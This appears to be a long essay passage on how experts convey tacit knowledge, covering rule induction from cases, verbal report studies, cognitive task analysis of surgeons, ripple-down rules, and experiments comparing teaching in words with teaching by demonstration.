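Before the program could learn anything, someone had to decide that attributes such as yellow halos were worth recording. Michie acknowledged that only a specialist could supply the list. He found that experts could easily name what to measure, though they often named more attributes than the final rules needed. The program then learned from cases how to combine the attributes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using instructions and cases together than for replacing instructions with cases.

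In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, a critique from the Open University, Brian Bloomfield considered the attributes perhaps the most crucial input and asked how anyone could know that the list was sufficient. If experts can't account for everything they know, they may leave out an attribute just as they leave out a rule. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program, the coordinates of ten points, each marked as on or off the line y = x. The program divided the plane into blocks labelled "yes" or "no" instead of finding the rule "x equals y", so it would misjudge many new points.

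Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction* that the program would find the line immediately if someone added the attribute "x equals y". They pointed out that no rule, even a handwritten one, can go beyond the terms available to it. That is true, but it means that the program needed someone to state the one distinction that mattered. Similarly, the robot could not learn to keep a cup upright because its list of possible goals did not mention tilting. Bratko and Michie also disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

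Bloomfield also doubted that experts who could not explain their decisions could choose a good set of examples. Bratko and Michie replied that their ability to do so was "a regular empirical finding" and cited the soybean case. But the soybean data don't quite settle the question, because they are not a record of Jacobsen's own decisions. The 1983 report attributes the diagnoses to plant pathologists in general, and Michie calls them confirmed. The induced rules could therefore include facts about soybeans that Jacobsen did not know, even tacitly.

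Measuring how much an expert knows but can't say requires comparing the expert's own decisions on new cases with the decisions that the expert's stated rules would give. Michie reports no score for Jacobsen diagnosing the 376 plants himself. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, measured experts' accuracy but did not ask them for rules. Five specialists were right 64 per cent of the time about whether breast cancer would return, and the induced rules were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on how far the researchers had simplified them. On the location of a primary tumour, which had 22 possible answers, four cancer specialists scored 42 per cent, four general internists 32 per cent and the rules between 29 and 41 per cent. The researchers had again induced the rules from what turned out to be true of the patients.

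Michie explained the difference between these two kinds of record with a student project on the Dow Jones share index. The student, Helmut Braun, could train a program on several years of a professional forecaster's predictions or on the index's actual movements. Michie expected the actual movements to work better, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict the index. But a record of someone's decisions may be the only kind available for learning what that person wants. The potter's folder shows which claims the potter refunded, but no later event will show which claims deserved a refund.

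Some evidence suggests that programs can capture an expert's judgements. Michie mentions EARL, an expert system for finding faults in large electrical transformers, which gave the same diagnosis as the expert behind it in all 30 test cases. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995), a review of research on expertise, describes formulas that researchers fitted to experts' past judgements. Such a formula usually did slightly better than the expert it came from, because it gave each piece of information the same weight every time. In these tasks, a learner could recover a usable policy from the expert's decisions.

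Bolger also describes the reverse case, knowledge that experts can state but that doesn't appear in records of past behaviour. Someone who can predict a neighbour's movements from habit will change the prediction on hearing that the neighbour has broken a leg. A formula based on past behaviour can't account for the broken leg because none appears in the record, though the expert could have stated its importance in a sentence.

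A rule can reproduce an expert's decisions without resembling the expert's reasons. The 1983 report gives an induced rule for purple seed stain with two alternative sets of conditions. One set requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no condition about discoloured seeds. It presumably worked because few other diseases in the data fit that description. The rule might therefore misclassify a new disease with normal leaves and shrivelled seeds as purple seed stain, a mistake a pathologist would not make.

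For the harder version of the rook-and-knight chess problem, Quinlan chose 49 attributes and gave ID3 715 positions. ID3 took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree that was as accurate as the program that had taken him months, and ran five times as fast. When Michie's colleagues showed the tree to a chess master, he could not understand any part of it. Michie worried about such opaque rules in nuclear power stations and missile warning systems, and his laboratory began to split problems into small parts so that people could read the result. Opacity also makes it harder to convey intent, because an expert who cannot follow a rule cannot say where it departs from what they meant.

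### Asking people for their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot report what guides their behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

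In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named products of various kinds. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of the detergent Tide. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked for their reasons, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mother using it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements much as an outside observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

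These studies show that people can be wrong about causes they are badly placed to notice. Each shopper saw a single row of stockings, and the effect of position appears only when someone adds up the choices of many shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may have looked along the row from left to right and put off deciding until they had seen more. A shopper could probably have described doing that if asked what they did rather than why they preferred the pair.

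Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent studied something closer to a skill in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). Participants managed a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tons by changing the number of workers. With output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, the computer used the following rule, in which the last term was −1, 0 or 1 at random:

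new output = 2 × workers − previous output + random change

Suppose output is at 6 and the target is 9. A good manager first hires 700 or 800 workers, then adjusts according to the latest output. The obvious choice is 900, the number that would hold output at 9 once it was there. But if the manager hires 900 and keeps them, output jumps to 12, falls back to 6, and keeps swinging between the two, ignoring the random term.

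Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Teaching them how it worked improved their answers but not their control. Those who controlled the factory better tended to give worse answers. This is probably the clearest experimental support for the first premise, because it measured performance and explanation in the same people and found that each could improve without the other. However, the questions mostly asked people to predict the output from a given number of workers, while running the factory meant choosing the number of workers for a desired output. Someone could have learned what to do in particular situations and still failed such a test.

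Berry and Broadbent also found that people did control the factory better when they received the explanation and then had to give reasons aloud for each decision as they worked. Neither the explanation nor giving reasons aloud was enough on its own.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to at the moment, and that many failures came from researchers asking at the wrong time or for the wrong thing. People who think aloud during a task report what is in mind, but those who explain afterwards why they did something must reconstruct it, and may fill the gaps with theories of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson recorded.

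Their account predicts that thinking aloud slows people down without changing how well they do, whereas having to explain changes the thinking itself. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* Thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero, with a correlation of −0.03. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, which fits what happened in the sugar factory.

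This makes thinking aloud a fairly safe way to collect evidence, but the evidence is still incomplete. Ericsson and Simon accepted that practice can make the steps of a task automatic, so that people no longer attend to them and can't report them. The most practised people are therefore likely to leave out the most. A potter who talks while packing might say "that corner's loose", which they would never have thought to mention in an interview, and still be unable to say how they felt it.

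On this evidence, people apply distinctions that they cannot state when asked in the ordinary way, though better questions, thinking aloud and reviewing their own mistakes can help them state more. There is much less evidence in these studies on whether the unstated distinctions are useful. Bolger cites expert soil judges who took irrelevant materials into account when classifying samples, and a review of more than fifty comparisons in which experience added almost nothing to the accuracy of clinical psychologists. A program trained on the choices of the 52 passers-by would learn to favor the stockings on the right, a preference that none of them could have stated.

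## What experts leave out when they teach

A demonstration can convey an expert's unstated distinctions only if those distinctions change something the learner can see. In physical skills, they usually do. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) points out that a pupil who watches a tennis teacher serve may get a more accurate idea of the movement than the teacher could put into words, because the pupil can see the teacher's elbow.

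Judgement is harder to observe, because a trainee can see everything an expert does and still miss the reasoning behind it. The same book describes a technician who finds a warning light flashing, a dial reading "off" and an alarm sounding, then checks the power supply, swaps a circuit board and resets a gauge. A trainee might conclude that each sign calls for one of the three actions. But the technician may have recognised the three signs together as a particular fault, in which case the same light alongside other signs would call for a different repair.

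To measure how much an expert leaves out when teaching, researchers need a list of the judgements the expert made. They usually compile it with interview methods from the same years as the first expert systems.

### How cognitive task analysis works

*Cognitive task analysis* uses structured interviews and observation to bring out the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) traces the phrase to the 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical jobs and the older ways of analysing work, which recorded visible movements, no longer covered much of what people did.

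An analyst starts by reading manuals and talking to people in the trade, then asks an expert to divide the task into three to six steps and mark the ones that take difficult thinking. The potter might list choosing a box, wrapping the bowl, filling the gaps and sealing the box, and mark filling the gaps as difficult. The analyst then asks about that step in detail: what the potter looks or feels for, what tricks help, and where a beginner would go wrong. The analyst records the answers in a grid of cues, strategies and common mistakes, and compares them across several experts. The experts often then review the combined account until they agree on it.

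In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995) sort the available methods into three groups. An analyst can study the tasks that experts usually perform, interview the experts, or set them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without direct questions. In one contrived task, chess players look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then try to rebuild it. Masters place about 25 pieces correctly and beginners five or six, but when the pieces are placed at random, the masters do no better than the beginners. The masters evidently see familiar patterns, which the researchers could establish without any explanation from them.

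The kind of knowledge experts reveal depends on how researchers elicit it. The National Research Council cites a study in which telephone system operators gave mostly facts when researchers asked them to identify features of the system. When the researchers asked them to act in particular situations, their actions revealed procedures.

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the *critical decision method* from an older interview technique. The interviewer asks an expert to choose one difficult case that they handled themselves, and spends up to two hours on it. Suppose the potter remembers posting a long-spouted teapot abroad in the week before Christmas. The interviewer first draws up a timeline, in which the potter wrapped the pot, closed the box and shook it, then opened it again and cut a cardboard collar for the spout.

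The interviewer goes back to each point where the potter could have done something else, and asks what they noticed, what they took it to mean and what other options they considered. Some questions are about goals, such as "What were your specific goals at this time?" Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks whether the potter would have reopened the box for a cheaper pot, or with the last post leaving in five minutes. An answer like "no, I'd have risked it" shows how the potter weighs breakages against time, which a film of that afternoon would not show.

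Hard cases are worth choosing because experts have more to tell when they have had to think a case through. In one study that the National Research Council describes, expert dermatologists recognised typical skin diseases faster than novices did but were slower on unusual ones, which they had to work through step by step. Yet *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of doctors and other clinicians and found that 64 dealt with routine events, 13 with challenging ones and three with rare ones. Of the 80 studies, 37 used the critical decision method, so at least 21 must have applied it to routine events, where experts probably have the least to report.

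### Surgeons who taught while operating

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an inspection of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Each taught a trainee who had little experience of the procedure and only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible.

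Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and tried to say what they had left out. An interviewer who had watched the films then questioned them about their thinking. The researchers used these interviews to write a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, then compared both lists with what each surgeon had said on film.

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
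|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One step is to pass the tube through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel. A surgeon who named this step got credit for saying what to do, but a trainee would still not know how to get the tube round the bend. Surgeon C named 13 of the 26 steps and explained how to do only seven.

The article gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. A score of 25 per cent is impossible with 14 decisions, so the scores are probably out of the 16 that the article lists. On that count, the surgeons described seven, four and six decisions. The 16 include how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, whether the patient is tolerating the procedure and whether the bowel is clean enough. Several are limits that any surgeon would insist on.

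These surgeons both demonstrated and described the procedure, but Sullivan and colleagues scored only their words. A trainee could see a surgeon lubricate the tube whether or not the surgeon mentioned it, so the figures for steps probably overstate what a watching trainee would have missed.

Watching helps much less when the expert doesn't mention a decision. A surgeon who judges that the patient is coping carries on, and so does one who has forgotten to check, so the two films would look alike. The judgement becomes visible only when the surgeon stops. Even then, the trainee sees that this patient was in too much discomfort, but not how much would have been acceptable. To work that out from films, the trainee would need cases above and below that limit, and some way to see the signs the surgeon was responding to. A film wouldn't show the pressure the surgeon feels on the tube, for example.

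This is an inference from the kind of decisions on the list. Sullivan and colleagues did not test what the trainees had learned, so a perceptive trainee may have picked up more than the transcripts suggest. Showing that demonstrations convey these decisions would still require a separate study in which trainees make the decisions themselves.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), produced similar results for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers again filmed three experts teaching, and recruited three more surgeons to help establish a standard list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 51 per cent of the 27 actions, 71 per cent of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the five decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 per cent of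 the actions.

Taken together, the teachers put about 40 per cent of the list into words. The same experts covered 44 per cent when they described the operation at the start of an interview. Having a learner present and the operation to point to evidently did not lead them to say more.

### Rejected options

Even when people think aloud, they tend to report what they are doing and not why they ruled out something else. The National Research Council gives the example of Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who solved problems aloud so that students could learn his strategies. When he was given a question about complicated equations, he tried simpler ones and looked for a pattern. He dropped his first attempt, saying, "I don't really see anything that I can push or that'll generalize." The students learned that he tried simple cases, but not how he could tell that this one wouldn't work.

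The options an expert rejects are often the best evidence of the limits they work within. If the potter considers putting two small bowls in one box and decides against it, the finished parcel contains one bowl, just as it would if the idea had never come up. A film of the packing therefore does little to show a learner which alternatives the expert took seriously.

A recording can still be a useful prompt for questions. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts clips of coronary bypass operations and asked them what the team was thinking. The experts identified 137 items: 33 decisions, 23 critical communications, 38 strategies and 43 pitfalls. The pitfalls were the largest group and are the hardest to learn by watching, because none of them happens in an operation that goes well.

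### The 70 per cent figure

Books and courses on training often claim that experts leave out about 70 per cent when they explain a task, but they differ on what that percentage measures. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in the course outline *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Swaby and colleagues, citing the cricothyrotomy study, write that experts may leave out "up to 70%" of the components and decision steps. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* instead gives the share remembered, saying that clinical teachers recall only about 30 per cent of their "automated" decisions and strategies.

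The figure fits a few small studies of surgeons. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged section of artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The four who worked from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Handling the instruments helped surgeons describe the steps more fully.

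Clark and colleagues also report that the interview was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the other two methods. This is a relative improvement: if an unaided surgeon mentions 30 points out of 100, an account 70 per cent more complete mentions 51 and still leaves out almost half.

In these studies, experts left out about 70 per cent of the decisions when they taught. The colonoscopy teachers left out 65 per cent on average, the shunt group nearly 70 and the cricothyrotomy teachers 73. The figure does not apply to everything an expert knows, since the cricothyrotomy teachers left out only half of the actions and about 60 per cent of the whole list. The studies also did not separate automatic decisions from deliberate ones.

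The evidence is also much more limited than its frequent repetition suggests. Each average comes from only three or four surgeons, and the studies overlap. Maura Sullivan and Richard Clark worked on both the colonoscopy and shunt studies, and the colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy studies took place at the same university. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so if each teacher had mentioned one more, the average share left out would have fallen from 73 to 53 per cent.

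### What counts as complete

A more serious problem is that the lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons who were being scored. Sullivan and colleagues had found no agreed list of the steps and decisions in a colonoscopy, so they wrote their own. A single analyst conducted the interviews, so nobody could check whether a second would have arrived at the same list.

Combining several experts' answers into one list makes each expert seem to leave out more than they did when teaching. Suppose three potters each mention ten points in an interview, six that all three share and four that only that potter mentions. The combined list has 18 points. A potter who then taught a helper all ten of their own points would cover only 56 per cent of the list, despite leaving out nothing they had told the interviewer.

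The cricothyrotomy study allows a rough correction for this. The experts covered 44 per cent of the list at first and 66 per cent after the interviewer prompted them. Their first descriptions therefore left out more than half of the full list, but about a third of what they could say with prompting. What they still missed may be things they could not state even with help, or points on which surgeons differ, and the published averages do not separate the two.

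Interviews can also produce explanations that are wrong. An interviewer who asks what cue led to a decision will usually get an answer, but shoppers who chose between identical stockings also gave reasons for their choice. Militello mentions evidence that experts describe an incident the same way three and five months later. That makes it less likely that they invent their accounts on the spot, but a person can also repeat a mistaken explanation.

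Better evidence comes from people who were not interviewed. In work published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method with nurses who care for premature babies. Militello reports that a separate group of nurses judged the findings of this line of research accurate, specific and useful. The interviews also revealed parts of the nurses' expertise that existing training materials did not cover. Nurses could presumably have learned these cues from one another at the bedside, so the cues may be missing from textbooks only because nobody had asked about them, not because nobody could state them. Agreement among nurses also does not prove that the cues predict illness, because people who trained together can share a mistaken belief.

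If the interviews recover real knowledge, novices taught from them should do better. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies of this, with 327 participants in total. In the pooled randomised trials, surgical trainees taught from the interviews scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure than those taught in the usual way, and 2.06 higher on technical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.36 means that the average trainee taught from the interviews knew more than about 91 per cent of the comparison group.

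Those effects are very large, and effects found in a few small trials often shrink in later research. Each of the two averages comes from four trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias, partly because they could not check the researchers' original plans. Nearly all the trials measured performance on simulators or models. The one that followed real patients had trainees insert tubes into large veins. It recorded no complications in the interview-based group and two in the other, too few to draw a conclusion.

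Medical students showed no measurable gain in technical performance in the two trials that enrolled only students. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of information. That would make sense if much of it consists of remarks like "stop when it starts to feel tight", which mean little to someone who has never felt that tightness.

The trials do not show that the benefit came from recovering hidden decisions. Courses built from these interviews also divide the procedure into clear steps, and Edwards and colleagues think this structure itself helps trainees. A fair test would compare the course with an equally well-organised one that left out the decisions recovered in the interviews.

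### Correcting one case at a time

Experts have difficulty stating complex rules. Donald Michie took this as a reason to learn from examples, but it led Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney to a different solution. They were maintaining Garvan ES1, an expert system that added comments to thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and handled about 6,000 reports a year. By the time it had some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, it was hard to maintain, because changing one rule could alter the conclusions of others.

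Compton and his colleagues had noticed that a specialist would look at a case, give an opinion and, if asked, point to a few features that supported it. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, the developers concluded that experts justify a conclusion rather than explain how they reached it, and that the justification fits the case in front of them and whatever alternative they are arguing against.

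*Ripple-down rules* make use of this habit. The expert never has to write a general rule, and steps in only when the program gets a case wrong. In Richards's example, the program has learned that an animal that croaks is a frog, so it calls a toad a frog. The expert corrects the label and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The program records this as an exception to the frog rule, so it applies only to animals that croak. A dachshund also has short back legs, but the program won't call it a toad because it doesn't croak.

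Gaines and Compton describe a thyroid case in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. A rule that had so far applied to one patient gave the wrong diagnosis for another. The program listed relevant differences between the two patients. The new patient was marked as sick, was not marked as ovulatory, and had a borderline high reading for thyroid-stimulating hormone. The expert chose sickness from the list, and the program added an exception to the rule for sick patients.

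The expert's rule could require any one, any two or all three of the differences, so seven possible rules fit both patients equally well. By pointing to a single feature, the expert supplied up to 2.8 bits of information that the correct diagnosis alone did not contain, with no more effort than answering "why is this one different?"

When Compton and a colleague rebuilt the Garvan system in this way, they needed about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones, and they could add ten an hour instead of about two a day. At those rates, the old system's 650 rules would take 325 days and the new system's 550 would take 55 hours. Part of the gain must have come from the program's structure, because nobody had to check each new rule against all the others. The speed is consistent with the idea that people explain single cases more easily than they state general rules, but it does not show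 how much of the gain came from that. The number of conditions in each rule is more direct evidence of how experts explain. The hand-built rules averaged 1.3 conditions, so the expert usually named only one distinguishing feature.

Programs could match the diagnoses without the expert's reasons. In a comparison that used 8,000 thyroid cases to build the rules and 1,514 to test them, the hand-built rules were wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Rules that Quinlan's ID3 program induced from the cases were wrong 2.71 per cent of the time, and those from a program by Gaines were wrong 2.31 per cent of the time, with only 195 rules. Gaines and Compton concluded that induction was at least as effective here as getting the knowledge from experts.

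Learning from what experts did can succeed when the record contains most of what their judgement depended on. A specialist who interprets a thyroid test, for example, works mainly from figures and notes already in the file. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, observed that medical expert systems seemed to have done best at interpreting laboratory data. A film of a colonoscopy, by contrast, leaves out what the surgeon felt and considered doing. Whether an expert's distinctions show in what they do therefore depends a good deal on whether the record includes the evidence they acted on and marks each decision, including decisions to carry on as before.

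Even a good record goes out of date. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 Garvan cases, spanning about ten years, into eight successive batches. Rules induced from the first batch were wrong for 4.3 per cent of the second and 12.3 per cent of the last. The hospital had changed some of its procedures in the meantime, and the old cases contained no sign that it would.

An expert who corrects cases one at a time can keep up with such changes. If two patients have identical records but need different diagnoses, the expert can also name a feature that nobody had thought to record, which induction from a fixed set of records cannot do. Specialists at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney built a later system this way, adding new features as they went. Some were new ranges for existing measurements, which a program could have found with enough data, but others were entirely new concepts that had to come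 from a person.

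## When words convey more than examples

Besides naming features that nobody has recorded, words can convey some rules better than examples can. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two rules of chess. You can teach someone how a rook moves by sliding one along a row and then along a column. Castling, in which the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook goes to the king's other side, is harder to teach this way because it has several conditions. Neither piece may have moved before, nothing may stand between them, and the king may not be in check or cross a square where it would be in check.

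A teacher can state in one sentence when castling is allowed, but someone who watches a player castle sees only how the pieces move. Every castling in a legal game meets all the conditions, so the watcher never sees one broken. A player who doesn't castle may be unable to, or may prefer another move. The condition that the king has never moved isn't visible on the board, because a king that has moved and come back looks the same as one that never moved.

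### Features, limits and priorities

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another father takes off his hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his right hand or put the hat under the seat. The first boy doesn't have to, because his father's instruction specifies which features count.

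Words can also show that an exception is deliberate. If the potter wraps 49 bowls twice and one bowl once, the helper can't tell whether the single wrap was a special case or a lapse. If the potter says "except the thick ones," the helper knows it was a special case.

Forbidding something without words is difficult, because people leave most things undone for no particular reason. *Can pictures say no or not?*, a study of advertisements, concluded that pictures can express negation, although linguists have claimed they are unsuited to it. A crossed-out cigarette on a wall forbids smoking, but the red line works because people have learned what it means, much as they learned the word "no". A cook could also act out a ban by reaching for a hot pan and snatching the hand back. An apprentice would learn to avoid that pan, but wouldn't know whether the danger was pans, hot things or that end of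 the kitchen.

A demonstrator's priorities show only when two goals conflict, and then only for that case. If the potter uses £2 of packing to protect a £40 bowl, this fits both "protect the pottery whatever it costs" and "never spend more on packing than the piece is worth". The helper can't work out from this example whether to spend £2 packing a £1 saucer, but would know if given either instruction.

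Words can refer to things that aren't there, including things that would be dangerous to demonstrate. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guide could see one patch, and could either recommend a particular mushroom or say how good or bad a feature was, such as the color blue. Some tourists would visit only that patch, while others would go on to one or three more that the guide couldn't see. Guides mostly recommended a mushroom when the tourist would visit one patch, and mostly described a feature when the tourist would visit more.

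If a tourist visits four mushroom patches and the guide has seen only the first, three quarters of the benefit of good advice comes from the other three. A helpful guide should therefore give advice that also applies to those patches. In simulations, a guide advising on a long enough trip described the value of green mushrooms, even though knowing it made no difference in the first patch.

An explanation can also include a reason, like the one that lets the potter's helper switch from newspaper to straw. People can manage without reasons as long as conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a plant that people have prepared for generations by copying steps they do not understand.

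### The shapes game

Sumers and colleagues compared words with examples directly by pairing 416 people as teachers and learners in an online game. The learner moved a figure around a screen with five objects in each corner. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Some kinds earned a point and the others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. In each of ten rounds, the learner had 30 seconds to study the screen and eight seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either sent messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

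The easy rule depended on one feature, such as colour. The intermediate rule combined two, so the good objects might be "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest rule combined all three. At the end, learners had to say which of the eight kinds were good.

Learners taught in words got more of these right, and their lead grew as the rules got harder. The published statistics imply that the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high with words as with demonstrations for the easy rule, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest.

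There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort eight kinds of object into good and bad. Each kind the learner sees the teacher collect halves the possibilities, so seeing three kinds leaves 32. The objects left behind are weaker evidence, because the teacher can't reach every corner in eight seconds. The seven-word description of the intermediate rule leaves only one possible sorting.

When many rules are possible, learners may settle for a simple one. Someone who sees a teacher pick up mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. Learners who watched demonstrations ended up with simpler rules than learners who were taught in words, but the evidence is weak. On a scale where the three rules score 1, 4 and 6, the gap was about half a point, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 22. Some teachers may also have simplified the rule on purpose, since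 a rough version already earns points.

The game also put demonstration at a disadvantage. Teachers had to replay the round the learner had just played, so they could not set up a revealing contrast, as a chess teacher can by rearranging the board. People who can design their own examples seem to use that freedom well. In an experiment with 151 people, reported in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, teachers made necklaces to convey patterns that a learner could reuse in new ones. Their necklaces were simpler than expected by chance. Good examples can therefore convey some abstract rules, though probably not one with as many conditions as castling.

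### When teacher and learner see different things

The teachers in the first experiment could describe the good objects because they saw the same colours and shapes as the learner. In a second experiment, with 568 people and only the two easier rules, some teachers saw which objects were good and bad, but not their colour, shape or fill. They could still refer to particular objects, with messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", but the learner had to work out what those two objects had in common. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, which gives more information than any demonstration. Most found this too laborious, and although they wrote more than teachers who could see the features, their learners understood less.

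Hiding the features made teaching in words much less effective but left demonstrations almost unaffected. Even for the easy rule, pairs who used words with the features hidden earned fewer points than pairs who used demonstrations. Demonstrations still worked because most teachers played the round as well as possible, which requires knowing only the values. Of 1,430 demonstrations, 1,078 earned the maximum score. Ho and colleagues found that people change how they perform a task when they mean to teach it, but these teachers showed little sign of doing so, perhaps because eight seconds was too short.

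Demonstrating was also easier than learning from a demonstration. With the intermediate rule, teachers who demonstrated rated the game as easy and their learners rated it as hard. When pairs used words, teachers and learners agreed that the game was easy if both could see the features and hard if they couldn't.

An earlier version of the game had produced the same pattern. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, analysed 164 pairs who played with objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles were worth nothing and squares were bad, and the colour determined how good or bad. These were the average final scores:

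| Teaching | Teacher saw colours, shapes and values | Teacher saw values only |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so advice in words didn't help, on average, when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw.

When teacher and learner could both see everything, words and demonstrations led to similar scores but taught different things. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up the general preference for circles. Those taught in words more accurately valued the most profitable combination, such as pink circles, but they depended on what the teacher thought to mention. Many teachers named the best objects right away but didn't mention until much later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

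Demonstrators' own scores did not count in this game, so they could have shown what to avoid by picking up a single bad object to reveal its value. Sumers and colleagues looked at the rounds where demonstrators had not played for the maximum score and found no clear strategy of this kind.

### When the teacher does not know the rule

The human teachers already had words for "pink" and "hollow", which might account for all of language's advantage. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks that started with no language. The teacher network received the point value of each colour and shape. It could send the student network either ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 or two examples, each showing which of three objects to choose. Training rewarded both networks when the student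 chose well, so the symbols gradually acquired meanings.

Demonstrations worked better than symbols with three colours and three shapes, but worse with four or more of each, and they became less effective as the number rose to six. From three to six of each, the number of possible three-object sets grows from 84 to 7,140, while the number of colours and shapes to describe grows only from six to 12. So language has an advantage on hard tasks even when the teacher has to invent it.

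Yu and colleagues also simulated less competent teachers by training the networks on fewer of the possible scoring schemes, from 70 per cent down to 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, students who learned from demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received symbols still did well above chance. The teachers who sent symbols used only two different messages at that level, which must have been broad generalisations.

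These teachers had less practice both at choosing objects and at explaining them. Their students had less practice too, because the two trained together. Such a network is more like a clumsy potter than a skilled one who can't explain the technique, so the result may not contradict the idea that showing is better when the teacher doesn't know the rule.

There is some evidence that people can get good results without understanding why. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), successive participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how high the wheel's centre of mass is, according to CNRS, the French national research organisation. Derex and colleagues tested whether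 participants understood each factor by showing them ten pairs of wheels and asking for predictions.

Most participants formed a simplistic theory based on whichever factor stood out. Passing these theories on had no noticeable effect on how fast the wheels improved, but it narrowed the range of things the next person tried. Explaining a rule can therefore do harm when the teacher has it wrong, because the learner stops looking for the part the teacher missed.

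### Two conditions

These results suggest that telling works better than showing when the teacher knows the rule and shares with the learner the concepts needed to state it. If either condition fails, showing tends to work better, as long as the teacher can do the task well and the relevant distinctions affect what the learner sees. For a very simple rule, the choice makes little difference.

There is good evidence that teaching in words requires shared concepts, since it broke down in two experiments that removed them. The evidence that the teacher must know the rule is weaker. The wheel experiment showed that poor explanations don't help, but it did not compare them with skilled demonstrations.

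We also can't learn from the shapes games how well demonstrations convey tacit knowledge. An expert who can't explain a correct choice still has to reach it from cues in the situation, whereas a teacher who sees only the values is given the right answers on the screen.

### Patients' names, house style and considerate driving

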